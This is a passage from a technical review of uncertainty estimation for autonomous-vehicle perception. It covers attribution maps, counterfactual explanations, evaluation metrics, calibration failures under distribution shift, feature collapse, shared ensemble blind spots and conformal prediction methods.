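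Their measure of data coverage has a similar weakness. It divides the number of relevant scenes by the size of the dataset. If 5,000 of 100,000 images show pedestrians in fog, the result is 5 per cent, even if all 5,000 come from one street on one morning.

The probability tables are the main obstacle. Domain experts fill in most of them at first, and simulation or driving data can refine them later. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define classes for rain, fog, snow, two kinds of lighting and speed, which make 1,350 combinations. If detection depended directly on all six conditions, someone would have to supply a probability for each combination. Intermediate nodes, such as one for overall visibility, shorten the tables but require assumptions about how the conditions combine.

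In a CARLA demonstration, the network updated its confidence as the simulated weather changed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance did not compare that confidence with the detector's actual errors. A value of 0.66 therefore reflects the experts' assumptions, and engineers cannot yet use it to set an alarm threshold. To use it as an error probability, they would have to fill the tables from labelled frames, add a sampling margin to each entry and test the calibration on new drives.

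## Explaining uncertainty by regions of the input

An uncertainty wrapper gives every frame in a leaf the same reason for its uncertainty, such as heavy rain or a distant pedestrian. Uncertainty attribution instead explains a single frame by dividing its uncertainty estimate among pixels or larger regions. The result is usually a heat map, which researchers create by hiding regions, calculating gradients, changing the image until the uncertainty falls, or comparing the explanations of several networks.

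### Where the output is uncertain and what caused it

A network that labels pixels also provides a map of its uncertainty. In *Bayesian SegNet* (2015), an early example, uncertainty on road scenes was high at the boundaries between classes and on visually ambiguous objects. In *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (2022), a network trained on Cityscapes and run on Indian roads had high uncertainty on power lines and road dividers, and the uncertain areas largely matched the labelling errors.

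Such a map shows where the output is uncertain, which may not be where the cause is. If a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs, the uncertain pixels may be on the pedestrian's upper body, whereas an attribution map should highlight the van, which causes the uncertainty.

With an object detector, engineers must first choose which number to explain, such as the entropy of one box's class or the variance of its distance. A missed object has no box, so they would have to explain the output of a separate miss predictor.

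### Hiding regions and calculating gradients

*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) compares five ways to find the regions that lower an image classifier's confidence. The confidence score is the probability that the classifier is right if the image is familiar, multiplied by the probability that the image is familiar.

- **Cropping** scores each cell of a grid as a separate image.
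- **Masking** keeps one segment of the image and hides the rest.
- **Perturbation** alters one segment and records whether the score rises. If it rises from 0.38 to 0.85, that segment caused most of the doubt.
- **Gradients** measure how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, averaged over a segment.
- **Reconstruction** hides one segment and has another network fill it in. A poor match with the original suggests that the segment is unfamiliar.

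Pohland and Tomlin marked by hand which regions of the test images contained features absent from the training data, then checked whether each method found those regions. The gradient and reconstruction methods were the most promising, with high accuracy and short computation times. Perturbation needs a new score for every segment, so an image with 100 segments needs 100 runs, whereas one backward pass through the network gives all the gradients.

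Evidential networks can produce separate maps of missing and conflicting evidence. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) calculates missing evidence as the number of classes divided by the sum of that number and the total evidence. With three classes and no evidence, the result is 3/3, or 1. With 20 units of evidence each for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" and none for "car", the result is 3/43, or 0.07, but the evidence conflicts. An engineer might collect new kinds of images in the first case and more examples that help distinguish pedestrians from cyclists in the second.

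To draw the maps, Jeong and colleagues use a gradient method that splits each class output exactly into contributions from the input and from the network's internal constants. They weight these contributions by the network's belief in each class to map missing evidence, and compare pairs of classes to map conflict. The exact split does not settle whether evidential networks measure missing knowledge at all. If the total evidence mostly reflects a training penalty, the map accurately shows which regions contribute to that total, but not where the network lacks knowledge.

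### Changing the image until the uncertainty falls

A counterfactual explanation is an altered image on which the network would be more certain. The difference between the two images is meant to reveal the cause of the uncertainty. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced the best-known method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). It uses a generative network that compresses an image into a short code and draws an image from such a code:

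1. Compress the uncertain image into a code.
2. Draw an image from the code and measure the perception network's uncertainty about it.
3. Add a penalty for the difference from the original image.
4. Adjust the code to lower this sum, and repeat up to 35 times.
5. Highlight the pixels that differ between the final image and the original.

Suppose one candidate has an uncertainty of 0.2 and a difference penalty of 0.3, while another has 0.1 and 0.7. CLUE selects the first because its sum is lower, at 0.5 instead of 0.8. Searching through codes keeps the result realistic. When Antorán and colleagues changed the pixels of a handwritten digit directly along the gradient, the uncertainty fell but the change looked like noise, whereas CLUE produced a plausible digit with a corrected lower part.

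The explanation depends on the quality of the generative network. Antorán and colleagues found that a weak network lowers the uncertainty just by failing to reproduce details, and the map then highlights those details. In driving, if the network cannot reproduce small, distant pedestrians, the map might highlight them regardless of what caused the uncertainty.

One image can also have several valid counterfactuals. An engineer who sees only a brighter version of a street may not learn that removing a reflection would also have lowered the network's uncertainty. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) describes how to generate several counterfactuals for each input and how to summarize them over many inputs to audit a network.

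Pohland and Tomlin tested counterfactuals on a classifier of German speed-limit signs (*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, 2025). They chose 600 images with six known causes of low confidence: an unfamiliar sign, brightness, contrast, colour saturation, noise and coarse pixels. All of these except the unfamiliar sign, which is confined to one region, affect the whole image, so a heat map has no particular region to highlight.

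| Method (Pohland and Tomlin) | Counterfactuals with high confidence | Distance from real images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the pixels | 98% | 83.6 | 2.9 s |
| Adjust the pixels, keep the classifier's features similar | 96% | 80.1 | 5.4 s |
| Compress and redraw the image | 75% | 8.7 | 0.014 s |
| Adjust the compressed code | 100% | 8.5 | 4.3 s |
| Redraw the most similar calibration image | 91% | 9.2 | 0.016 s |

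The distance from real images measures how much each set of counterfactuals differs from a set of real signs, so lower is better. Adjusting pixels raised this distance above the 29.8 of the original low-confidence images, making them less realistic even though the visible changes were tiny. Adjusting the code worked best but takes about 4.3 seconds, or 43 frames at ten frames a second, so it suits analysis after a drive.

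The unfamiliar signs showed a limit of 20 km/h, which was not among the seven limits in the training set. A generator trained on those seven is likely to turn such a sign into one of them, so the counterfactual could show a clear 30 km/h sign. It would correctly suggest that the digits caused the uncertainty, but nobody should treat it as a corrected image of the road.

### Shapley values for entropy and interval width

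Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When Shapley values are used to explain uncertainty, the players are regions or other features of the input. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the payoff is entropy. The calculation keeps some features fixed, draws the others from the data, and averages the entropy.

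Suppose an image has two regions, a pedestrian and the background. The average entropy over all images is 0.3 bits. It is 0.5 with only this pedestrian fixed, 0.4 with only this background fixed, and 0.9 with both fixed. Fixing the pedestrian first adds 0.2 bits, and fixing it second adds 0.5, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The background's Shapley value is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.6 bits, the amount by which this image's entropy exceeds the average. A negative value would mean that a region makes the network more certain than usual.

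The number of combinations doubles with each added region. Twenty regions have more than a million, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of them. Drawing regions independently can also produce impossible scenes, such as a pedestrian from one image pasted into the sky of another.

Koenen and colleagues extend the method to outputs that depend on each other, such as a pedestrian's predicted positions after one and two seconds. A feature might not change the uncertainty of either position but still affect whether both predictions are wrong together. Explaining each position separately would assign that feature no importance. Koenen and colleagues tested the extension on forecasting, not on images.

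The payoff can also be the width of a conformal prediction interval, as Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) propose in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*. The exact version trains a separate model for every combination of features, so ten features require 1,024 models. Approximating the result by sampling 50 orders in which to add the features requires at most 500 models. If the interval has the same width for every input, as in the simplest conformal method, every input gets the same explanation. Training this many models is hardly practical for regions of a camera image, but it could work for a small model that predicts distance errors from rain, speed and light.

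### The covariance method

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) explains the disagreement between ensemble members or dropout runs. Its covariance method uses an ordinary explanation method to divide each member's output among the regions of the image, then measures how much each region's share varies between members.

Suppose three members give raw scores for "pedestrian" and two regions account for the whole score.

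| Region | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blurred shape | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.107 |
| Total score | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.107 |

The members agree about the kerb, so it adds nothing to the uncertainty. The average credit for the blurred shape is 0.5, and the squared differences from it are 0.16, 0 and 0.16. These average 0.107, which equals the variance of the total score, so the shape accounts for all the uncertainty. A map of the average credit would have shown only that the shape matters more than the kerb.

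Regions can also offset each other. Suppose a lamp post contributes a further 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Its variance is 0.027, but the total scores become 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and their variance falls to 0.027. The lamp post gets more credit from members that give the shape less, and the covariance between the two regions is −0.053. The full calculation counts this covariance twice:

0.107 + 0.027 − 2 × 0.053 = 0.027

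A heat map can show only one value per region. Bley and colleagues' simpler summary shows each region's variance and drops the covariances. In this example, the displayed values add up to 0.133, five times the actual uncertainty. Their alternative gives each region its variance plus its covariances with other regions, which is 0.053 for the shape and −0.027 for the lamp post. These values add up to the actual uncertainty, but a negative value is harder to read.

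The simpler summary, which uses only the variances, nevertheless did better in tests on seven tabular datasets. The tests replaced the inputs one by one, starting with the one given the most credit for the uncertainty, and measured how quickly the uncertainty fell. Lower scores mean a faster fall. With ensembles of ten networks, the variances alone scored 0.269 on average, compared with 0.284 with the covariances included. Applying the same underlying explanation method directly to the uncertainty scored 0.288, so the improvement was modest. Plain gradients were much worse, at 0.482.

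A test on portraits is closer to camera perception. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to distinguish men from women, leaving out images with glasses. On new portraits, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. After further training on the omitted images, this uncertainty fell and accuracy rose from 97.9 to 98.2 per cent. An experiment with hats had similar results. They analysed the 100 portraits whose uncertainty had fallen most after the extra training, which made a clear result more likely.

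The method can reveal only disagreement between members. If every member confidently labels a pedestrian as road, the variance is zero and so is every value on the map. Some of the underlying explanation methods also attribute none of the uncertainty to an input whose value is zero. If black pixels have the value zero, a patch of dead pixels could cause the uncertainty without appearing on the map. Bley and colleagues transformed the inputs to avoid this problem in a study of electricity prices.

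### Testing whether the explanation is right

A convincing heat map can still be wrong. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) propose eight measures of five properties of such explanations. One property, conveyance, is whether uncertainty added to part of the input reaches the explanation.

| Property | Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping | How quickly uncertainty falls as the most credited features disappear |
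| Consistency | Repeatability, by value and by rank (two measures) | Whether repeated runs on one input give the same explanation |
| Continuity | Relative input stability | How much the explanation changes after a tiny change in the input |
| Compactness | Complexity | How widely the credit is spread |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | Whether a feature rises in the ranking after someone makes it unusual |
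| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity, by value and by rank (two measures) | Whether the explanation matches one calculated from the effect of dropout |

The covariance method was tested with several underlying explanation methods, on wine quality data with 11 measurements per wine and on images of handwritten digits. On the wine data, three methods without random sampling ranked the features almost identically in repeated runs, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. For two methods that sample at random, the correlations were between 0.005 and 0.13. An engineer who repeated the analysis with one of these two methods could find a different apparent cause of the uncertainty each time.

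To test conveyance, Schiller and colleagues moved one wine measurement far outside its usual range. If its rank improves from tenth to second, the score is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. The three methods without random sampling averaged about 0.7. On the digits, they inverted the colours of small patches, and every method's average was between −0.14 and −0.44.

The scores could be negative even if the explanations did not ignore the patches, because falls in rank count for much more than rises. A fall from second to tenth place, for example, scores −4. An explanation that ranked the 11 wine measurements at random both times would average about −0.65, not zero. Schiller and colleagues question whether the measure suits images.

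Agreement between methods was also low. Schiller and colleagues checked whether different methods scored well and badly on the same inputs. The average correlation was below 0.5 in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered eight measures on two datasets. This does not directly show that the methods highlight different pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites more direct evidence from a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same output was below 0.5. It covered explanations of predictions, but most methods for explaining uncertainty build on the same techniques.

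Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that the heat map doesn't show. For example, a method may compare the image with a black image, a blurred copy or an average of other images. A dark coat may seem irrelevant when the comparison image is black but stand out when it is an average street scene. They recommend that researchers report such choices with every result.

### Evidence from driving images

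Results on wine measurements and centred digits are weak evidence about driving, because a street scene contains many objects of different sizes and the object that matters may cover only a few pixels. Bley and colleagues' portraits and the speed-limit signs are more realistic, but each image shows one main subject.

*Camera Agnostic Two-Head Network for Ego-Lane Inference* (2024) presents a network that identifies which lane the car is in. The researchers tested its uncertainty estimate by hiding more and more of the road image, starting from the edges. The uncertainty became high once the lane boundaries were no longer visible. This is good evidence that the estimate depends on the lane boundaries, but the test did not assess whether an attribution map would have highlighted them.

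A suitable test for driving would add known causes of uncertainty, such as a smear on the lens or an object absent from the training data, to labelled street scenes. Researchers could then count how often the map ranks the region containing the added cause first, with separate results for small and missed objects. Some images should contain a smear that does not raise the uncertainty, because a map that always highlights smears would otherwise seem perfect.

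### What engineers and assessors can use

Engineers can use the maps to decide which data to collect. If the uncertainty in 200 frames concentrates on three-wheeled delivery carts, they can add images of such carts to the training set and check whether both the uncertainty and the errors fall. The glasses experiment followed this procedure.

A lens fault such as a smear should leave a different pattern, because it stays at the same pixels while the scenery shifts as the car moves. Averaging the maps from 1,000 frames would therefore blur the street and leave the smear visible. The engineer can confirm the cause by cleaning the lens and driving the route again.

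A planner could also use regional estimates while driving. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) estimates confidence for each segment of a camera image and uses the estimates to plan a robot's path. If the planner can steer around an unfamiliar segment, it doesn't require an explanation of why the segment is unfamiliar.

A map of a single frame is much less useful to an assessor without an error rate, and another method might highlight a different region of the same frame. A developer could also select the ten most convincing maps from thousands.

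Maps can still support claims about how well a developer finds and fixes faults. If a developer claims that a diagnostic tool finds dirt on the lens, an assessor can count its successes on images with known dirt. Pohland and Tomlin's hand-labelled regions allow this kind of count. A single map can also expose a problem, for example if the uncertainty about pedestrians turns out to depend on a billboard. But maps cannot replace a count of misperceptions, because even correct explanations of every alarm would not reveal errors that raised no alarm.

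### A study with users

Antorán and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict when a network will be uncertain. Forty graduate students in machine learning, in four groups of ten, answered 18 questions each. In each question, the students saw one case the network was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The groups differed only in how the researchers had chosen the certain case.

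| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by other people | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
| One step along the gradient | 53% |

CLUE helped the students considerably, but they did little better than guessing with the gradient-based cases. The questions used tabular data about law students and criminal defendants, and none of the participants was a safety assessor. Predicting uncertainty is also a different task from finding a faulty lens or judging a safety claim. Schiller and colleagues still list user studies as future work.

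### Explanations in words

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. It could describe unusual scenes to an engineer sorting thousands of alarms. Most earlier work on such descriptions covered unusual events in video. Pohland and Tomlin instead prompted pretrained models to explain why a classifier had low confidence in a single image.

The explanations became much more accurate when the model also received a counterfactual image, because the comparison makes the task easier. A dark photograph of a sign might be normal for the time of day, but if the classifier is confident on a brighter version, the darkness is an obvious candidate for the cause of its uncertainty.

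The researchers could judge accuracy because they knew the cause of low confidence in each test image. On the road, an image may be dark, noisy and partly obscured at once, so low confidence may have several causes. The language model describes the images without access to the calculation that produced the uncertainty estimate. It may therefore attribute the uncertainty to a fallen tree that is in the scene, because fallen trees are unusual, when glare was the cause.

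Engineers can test a written explanation of uncertainty by changing the cause it names in the input. Suppose the estimated error probability is 30 per cent and the explanation given is low contrast. If restoring the contrast lowers the estimate to 5 per cent, the explanation is plausible. If the estimate only falls to 28 per cent, low contrast was at most a small part of the cause. Until an explanation has passed this test, engineers can use it to sort and search recordings, but should not record it as the reason for an alarm.

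## How the estimates fail when conditions change

Engineers set a monitor's thresholds and error probabilities using labelled recordings, so they have evidence for these values only in driving that resembles the recordings. When conditions differ (distribution shift), the perception network usually makes more errors. The monitor's uncertainty estimate should rise to match, but it can stay low for several reasons, which need different tests and remedies.

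### Calibration that does not carry over

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differ from the training data. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points across these 80 altered versions, with the 25th percentile in the second column and the 75th in the last.

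| Method (Ovadia and colleagues) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

In temperature scaling, engineers use unaltered images to set the confidence correction in advance. If distortion then reduces the network's accuracy more than its confidence, the correction is too small. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) measured this gap by rotating handwritten digits in steps of five degrees. By 90 degrees, the classifier's performance had dropped by over 90 per cent, but its confidence had dropped by only 14 per cent. The confidence still ranked the inputs fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 with the error, compared with 0.93 for an estimate from dropout. However,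 a confidence threshold chosen on upright digits would have been useless on the rotated ones.

Calibration also fails on roads, as the fog results in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* showed. Suppose a car slows down when the estimated probability of an error exceeds 20 per cent. If the monitor estimates a 10 per cent probability of error for a group of detections in fog, but 30 per cent of them are wrong, the car does not slow down.

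Bad weather can also leave less time for the alarm. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested detectors on stop signs in a driving simulator and checked the findings against recordings from a real vehicle. Poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, reduced performance most. They calculated that a vehicle travelling at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. On a wet, foggy road, the detector may therefore find the sign later even though the car needs more distance to stop.

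Engineers can spot lost calibration by plotting stated against observed error rates separately for each condition, since an average can hide it.

Ensembles worked best in the ImageNet comparison, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the gain did not come from size alone. The ensemble's calibration error still more than doubled between the lower and upper quartiles. On a dataset of advertising clicks, the ensemble's median error was 10.0 points, no better than the ordinary network's 9.7, and temperature scaling raised the error to 11.3.

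Another remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition the car can recognise. Neither remedy covers a condition missing from the calibration set.

### Rising confidence far from the training data

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks divide the input space into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, as a result, confidence approaches 100 per cent along almost any straight line away from the origin.

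This happens because the line eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the gap between the class scores grows in proportion to the distance. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is 0.3 times the distance and the score for "cyclist" is 0.1 times the distance. At a distance of 1, the gap is 0.2 and the softmax probability of "pedestrian" is 0.55. At a distance of 10, the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88, and at 50 the probability is above 0.9999. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would only double the distance at which the network reaches each level of confidence.

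Pixel values have a fixed range, so a camera image cannot move infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, but their experiments show that confidence is often too high anyway. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and tested it on images that belong to none of the ten classes. They also trained a version to give low confidence to noise images, including those on which it was most overconfident.

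| Test images (Hein and colleagues) | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the ten known classes | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Random noise | 83% | 10% |
| Classrooms | 74% | 75% |

With the remedy, confidence on noise was 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes. The remedy also worked well on house numbers and did not reduce accuracy on the known classes, but it did not help with classrooms. New objects on a road will probably look more like the classrooms than like noise, because they appear in natural scenes with familiar light and textures.

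To test for this failure, engineers can set the confidence threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images also pass. With ordinary training, 78 per cent of the images of house numbers passed. Training with noise reduced this to 12 per cent, but about two thirds of the images of classrooms passed with either kind of training.

Developers can also change the network's design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score outgrows the others as the input moves away from the training data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. The proof concerns inputs very far from the training data, so it may not cover a strange vehicle on an ordinary street, which may differ from a training image in only a few thousand pixels.

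### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Monitors that compare features with the training data should flag an unfamiliar vehicle even when the network's confidence is high. They fail if the network gives the vehicle the same features as a known object, a problem *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. The paper gives this as a possible reason why earlier distance and density methods did not match deep ensembles.

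Collapse occurs because training only teaches a network to separate the classes it has to name. Suppose a network can distinguish cars from pedestrians by the ratio of width to height, which for cars averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A cow with a ratio of 1.9 is a third of a standard deviation from the average car. If the network has discarded information about legs, fur and horns, no later calculation on its features can recover it.

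Ordinary tests cannot detect collapsed features. In an example from *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) with two crescent-shaped groups of points, networks with and without collapsed features had the same accuracy.

The usual remedy limits how much the network can shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs. If h(x) stands for the features of input x and d for a distance, the network should satisfy

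K₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ K₂ × d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from having large effects. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) enforces the limits with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + g(x). Spectral normalisation rescales the weights to limit how much g can stretch a distance. If g multiplies distances by at most 0.5, the complete layer multiplies them by between 0.5 and 1.5.

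These limits weaken with depth. After 20 such layers, the guaranteed minimum distance is 0.5²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original. The actual distance may be much larger, but the proof guarantees little in a deep network. Other parts of the network can break the limits. *On Feature Collapse* reports that batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values, could stretch distances about 12-fold in trained networks, so it needs to be constrained too.

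*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that choosing the distance measure is also difficult. Suppose an image has two million pixels. Brightening all of them by 10 levels changes the image 4.5 times as much, in Euclidean distance, as inserting a pedestrian by changing 1,000 pixels by 100 levels. A network that preserves pixel distances would therefore treat the harmless change in light as larger than the addition of a pedestrian.

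*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared the remedies experimentally. Training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Limiting the distances reduced it, mostly because of the residual connections. But preserving information that the task does not need can lower performance. A network trained on ordinary digits did worse on coloured digits when it was forced to keep colour. Collapse was still an open problem for methods that run the network once when *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposed another remedy.

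A monitor could instead use features from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a very broad collection of images. Because this training covers far more than cars and pedestrians, the features are more likely to distinguish the cow from the car. However, the vehicle then has to run a second large network. The features also reflect the foundation model's training, not the perception network's. The foundation model may place a rare trailer close to ordinary lorries even though the perception network cannot recognise it, and the monitor may flag an unusual shopfront that has no effect on perception.

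Engineers can test the features directly, whatever their source. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends testing for collapse on chosen aspects of the scene. For example, engineers could insert a cow, a fallen ladder and an overturned trailer into the same street image and check whether the feature distance increases each time. Such a test covers only the objects they thought to insert.

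### Blind spots that ensemble members share

Ensembles estimate uncertainty from disagreement between their members, so they fail when all members make the same mistake. Members trained on the same images are exposed to the same gaps and labelling errors in the data, even if their random starting weights differ.

Suppose each of five detectors misses 10 per cent of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, all five would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that 2 per cent of pedestrians wear clothing that appeared in no training image, that all five detectors miss these pedestrians, and that the other misses are independent. Each detector still misses 10 per cent of pedestrians overall, but all five now miss the same pedestrian in about 2 per cent of cases, 2,000 times as often.

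An uncertainty formula based on agreement between runs cannot detect an error that all the runs make. Vogt and colleagues, for example, run a network several times with dropout and count how many runs choose each class for a pixel. If three of five runs choose "road" and two choose "person", the uncertainty is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all five choose "road", the uncertainty is zero, even if the pixel belongs to a person.

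An ensemble can help very little in places it was not trained on. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) shows this in an experiment on trajectory prediction, the step after perception that forecasts where other road users will go. The dataset has about 388,000 training scenes and 37,000 test scenes. The test set contains two cities, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, that are absent from training, along with rain, sleet and snow. AUROC measures how well each method separates these unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

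| Method (De Vita and colleagues) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Driver-imitation network, one model | 0.528 |
| Driver-imitation network, five models | 0.521 |
| Second type of imitation network, one model | 0.518 |
| Second type of imitation network, five models | 0.509 |
| Density of internal features | 0.568 |
| Gradient method | 0.710 |

Guessing would score 0.5, and using five models instead of one did not improve the result. De Vita and colleagues' gradient method adds a small network that predicts the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. The car has already recorded both halves, so it can calculate the prediction error immediately. Its uncertainty score measures how strongly this error depends on the values entering the added network's last layer. The prediction error alone scored 0.51.

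An AUROC of 0.71 is a clear improvement, but it still means that 29 per cent of randomly chosen pairs are in the wrong order. The method also checks paths from the tracker, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, there is no path to check.

An ensemble with more varied members should have fewer failures in common. Vassilev and colleagues combine detectors with different designs and use the spread of their scores for a stop sign as a rough substitute for uncertainty. But all of these detectors were trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, so all of them could miss a kind of sign that the dataset lacks. Vassilev and colleagues also set scores below 0.20 to zero, so if every detector misses the sign, the spread, and so the estimated uncertainty, is zero too. This does not matter in their tests, because they know where the sign is and can see that the average score is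 low, but a car on the road does not know where the sign is.

Engineers should therefore report, for each condition, how often all ensemble members are wrong in the same way. If this number is high, adding another network trained on the same data will not help much. A lidar check or a network trained on different images is more likely to reduce it.

### Conformal intervals after a change

New weather breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires, and a new planner can break it too. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a change in how often the vehicle visits each state from a change in how perception behaves within a state.

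Suppose an interval for the position of a car ahead contains the true position 95 per cent of the time at short range and 75 per cent at long range. If three quarters of the calibration cases were at short range, the average coverage is 90 per cent. With a new planner that keeps a greater distance, only half of the cases might be at short range. Coverage would then fall to 85 per cent, even though neither the detector nor the weather had changed. Separate rates for short and long range would remain valid, and Scarbro and Mangal use such rates for each state. But these rates also become invalid when fog changes the detector's output at a given distance.

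### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in how common each condition is. It gives every calibration case the weight

w = frequency of its condition in use / frequency in the calibration set

Suppose a calibration set contains 900 objects in dry weather and 100 in rain, and the car will now spend half its time in rain. Each dry object gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each rain object a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. With the original margin of 14 pixels, the interval misses 6 per cent of dry objects and 46 per cent of rain objects. This averages 10 per cent on the calibration set but 26 per cent on the new drives. The weighted method enlarges the margin until the weighted share of misses is 10 per cent. A margin of 30 pixels might achieve this by missing 1 per cent of dry objects and 19 per cent of rain objects. The exact calculation also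 counts the new object, with its own weight, as a possible miss.

The correction requires no labels from the new drives, only an estimate of the weights. It mainly assumes that errors within each condition remain as common as before. If rain was light on the calibration roads and is heavy on the new roads, the interval is too narrow even though the weights are correct. If the calibration set has no fog, the method cannot correct for fog, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

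Large weights also reduce the amount of evidence. A common measure of the effective number of cases is (Σw)² / Σw². For the 1,000 objects in the example, it gives about 360, because the 100 objects in rain now determine half of the result.

### Adaptive conformal prediction and missing labels

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no model of the change. It adjusts the error allowance after each case:

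new allowance = old allowance + g × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last interval did not contain the true value and 0 otherwise, and g sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10 per cent and g = 0.01, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and each success raises the allowance by 0.1 points. One miss therefore offsets nine successes, which matches the 10 per cent target.

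The long-run miss rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing. If the allowance starts at 10 per cent, the difference between the average miss rate and the target is at most

(0.9 + g) / (g × number of cases)

At ten cases a second, this limit is 9.1 percentage points after 100 seconds, so the method could have missed almost twice as often as intended. After an hour, the limit is about 0.25 points. In the stopped-car scenario, missing 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, can lead to a crash. A guarantee about the average over an hour puts almost no limit on misses in such a short period.

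The greater obstacle is that an adaptive method needs feedback on whether each interval contained the true value. Human annotators can provide this weeks after the drive. The car can sometimes generate it sooner from its own detections. If it detects a stopped van at 30 metres, it can calculate where the van was in earlier frames and determine that it missed the van at 50 metres. This feedback is still late, and it exists only because the detector eventually found the van. An object that no sensor detects produces no label, so feedback from the car alone is biased towards easier objects. An adaptive method could therefore narrow its intervals while the detector was missing more and more of the difficult objects.

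In trajectory prediction, labels arrive quickly, so a car that predicts another vehicle's position three seconds ahead can measure its error three seconds later. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, use these errors to detect failures in which the predicted paths look plausible and the stated uncertainty does not rise.

The monitor compares each block of recent errors with the pattern in the training data. It subtracts a small allowance from the difference and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero. With an allowance of 0.2 and an alarm limit of 1, differences of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 give totals of 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, so the monitor raises the alarm after the fourth block. The comparison uses pairs of consecutive errors because errors switch between a low and a high level even in normal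 traffic.

| Monitor (Guo and Su) | Highway | Mixed urban | Unstructured urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's stated likelihood, AUROC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Running total of error differences, AUROC | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| False alarms of the running total at 95% detection | 24% | 31% | 39% |

Measured errors were far more informative than the predictor's own uncertainty, although the false-alarm rates are still too high for hard braking. A perception monitor cannot copy this method directly, because the true scene does not automatically become available a few seconds later. It could instead keep the same running total of disagreements between the camera and lidar, which the car can measure immediately.

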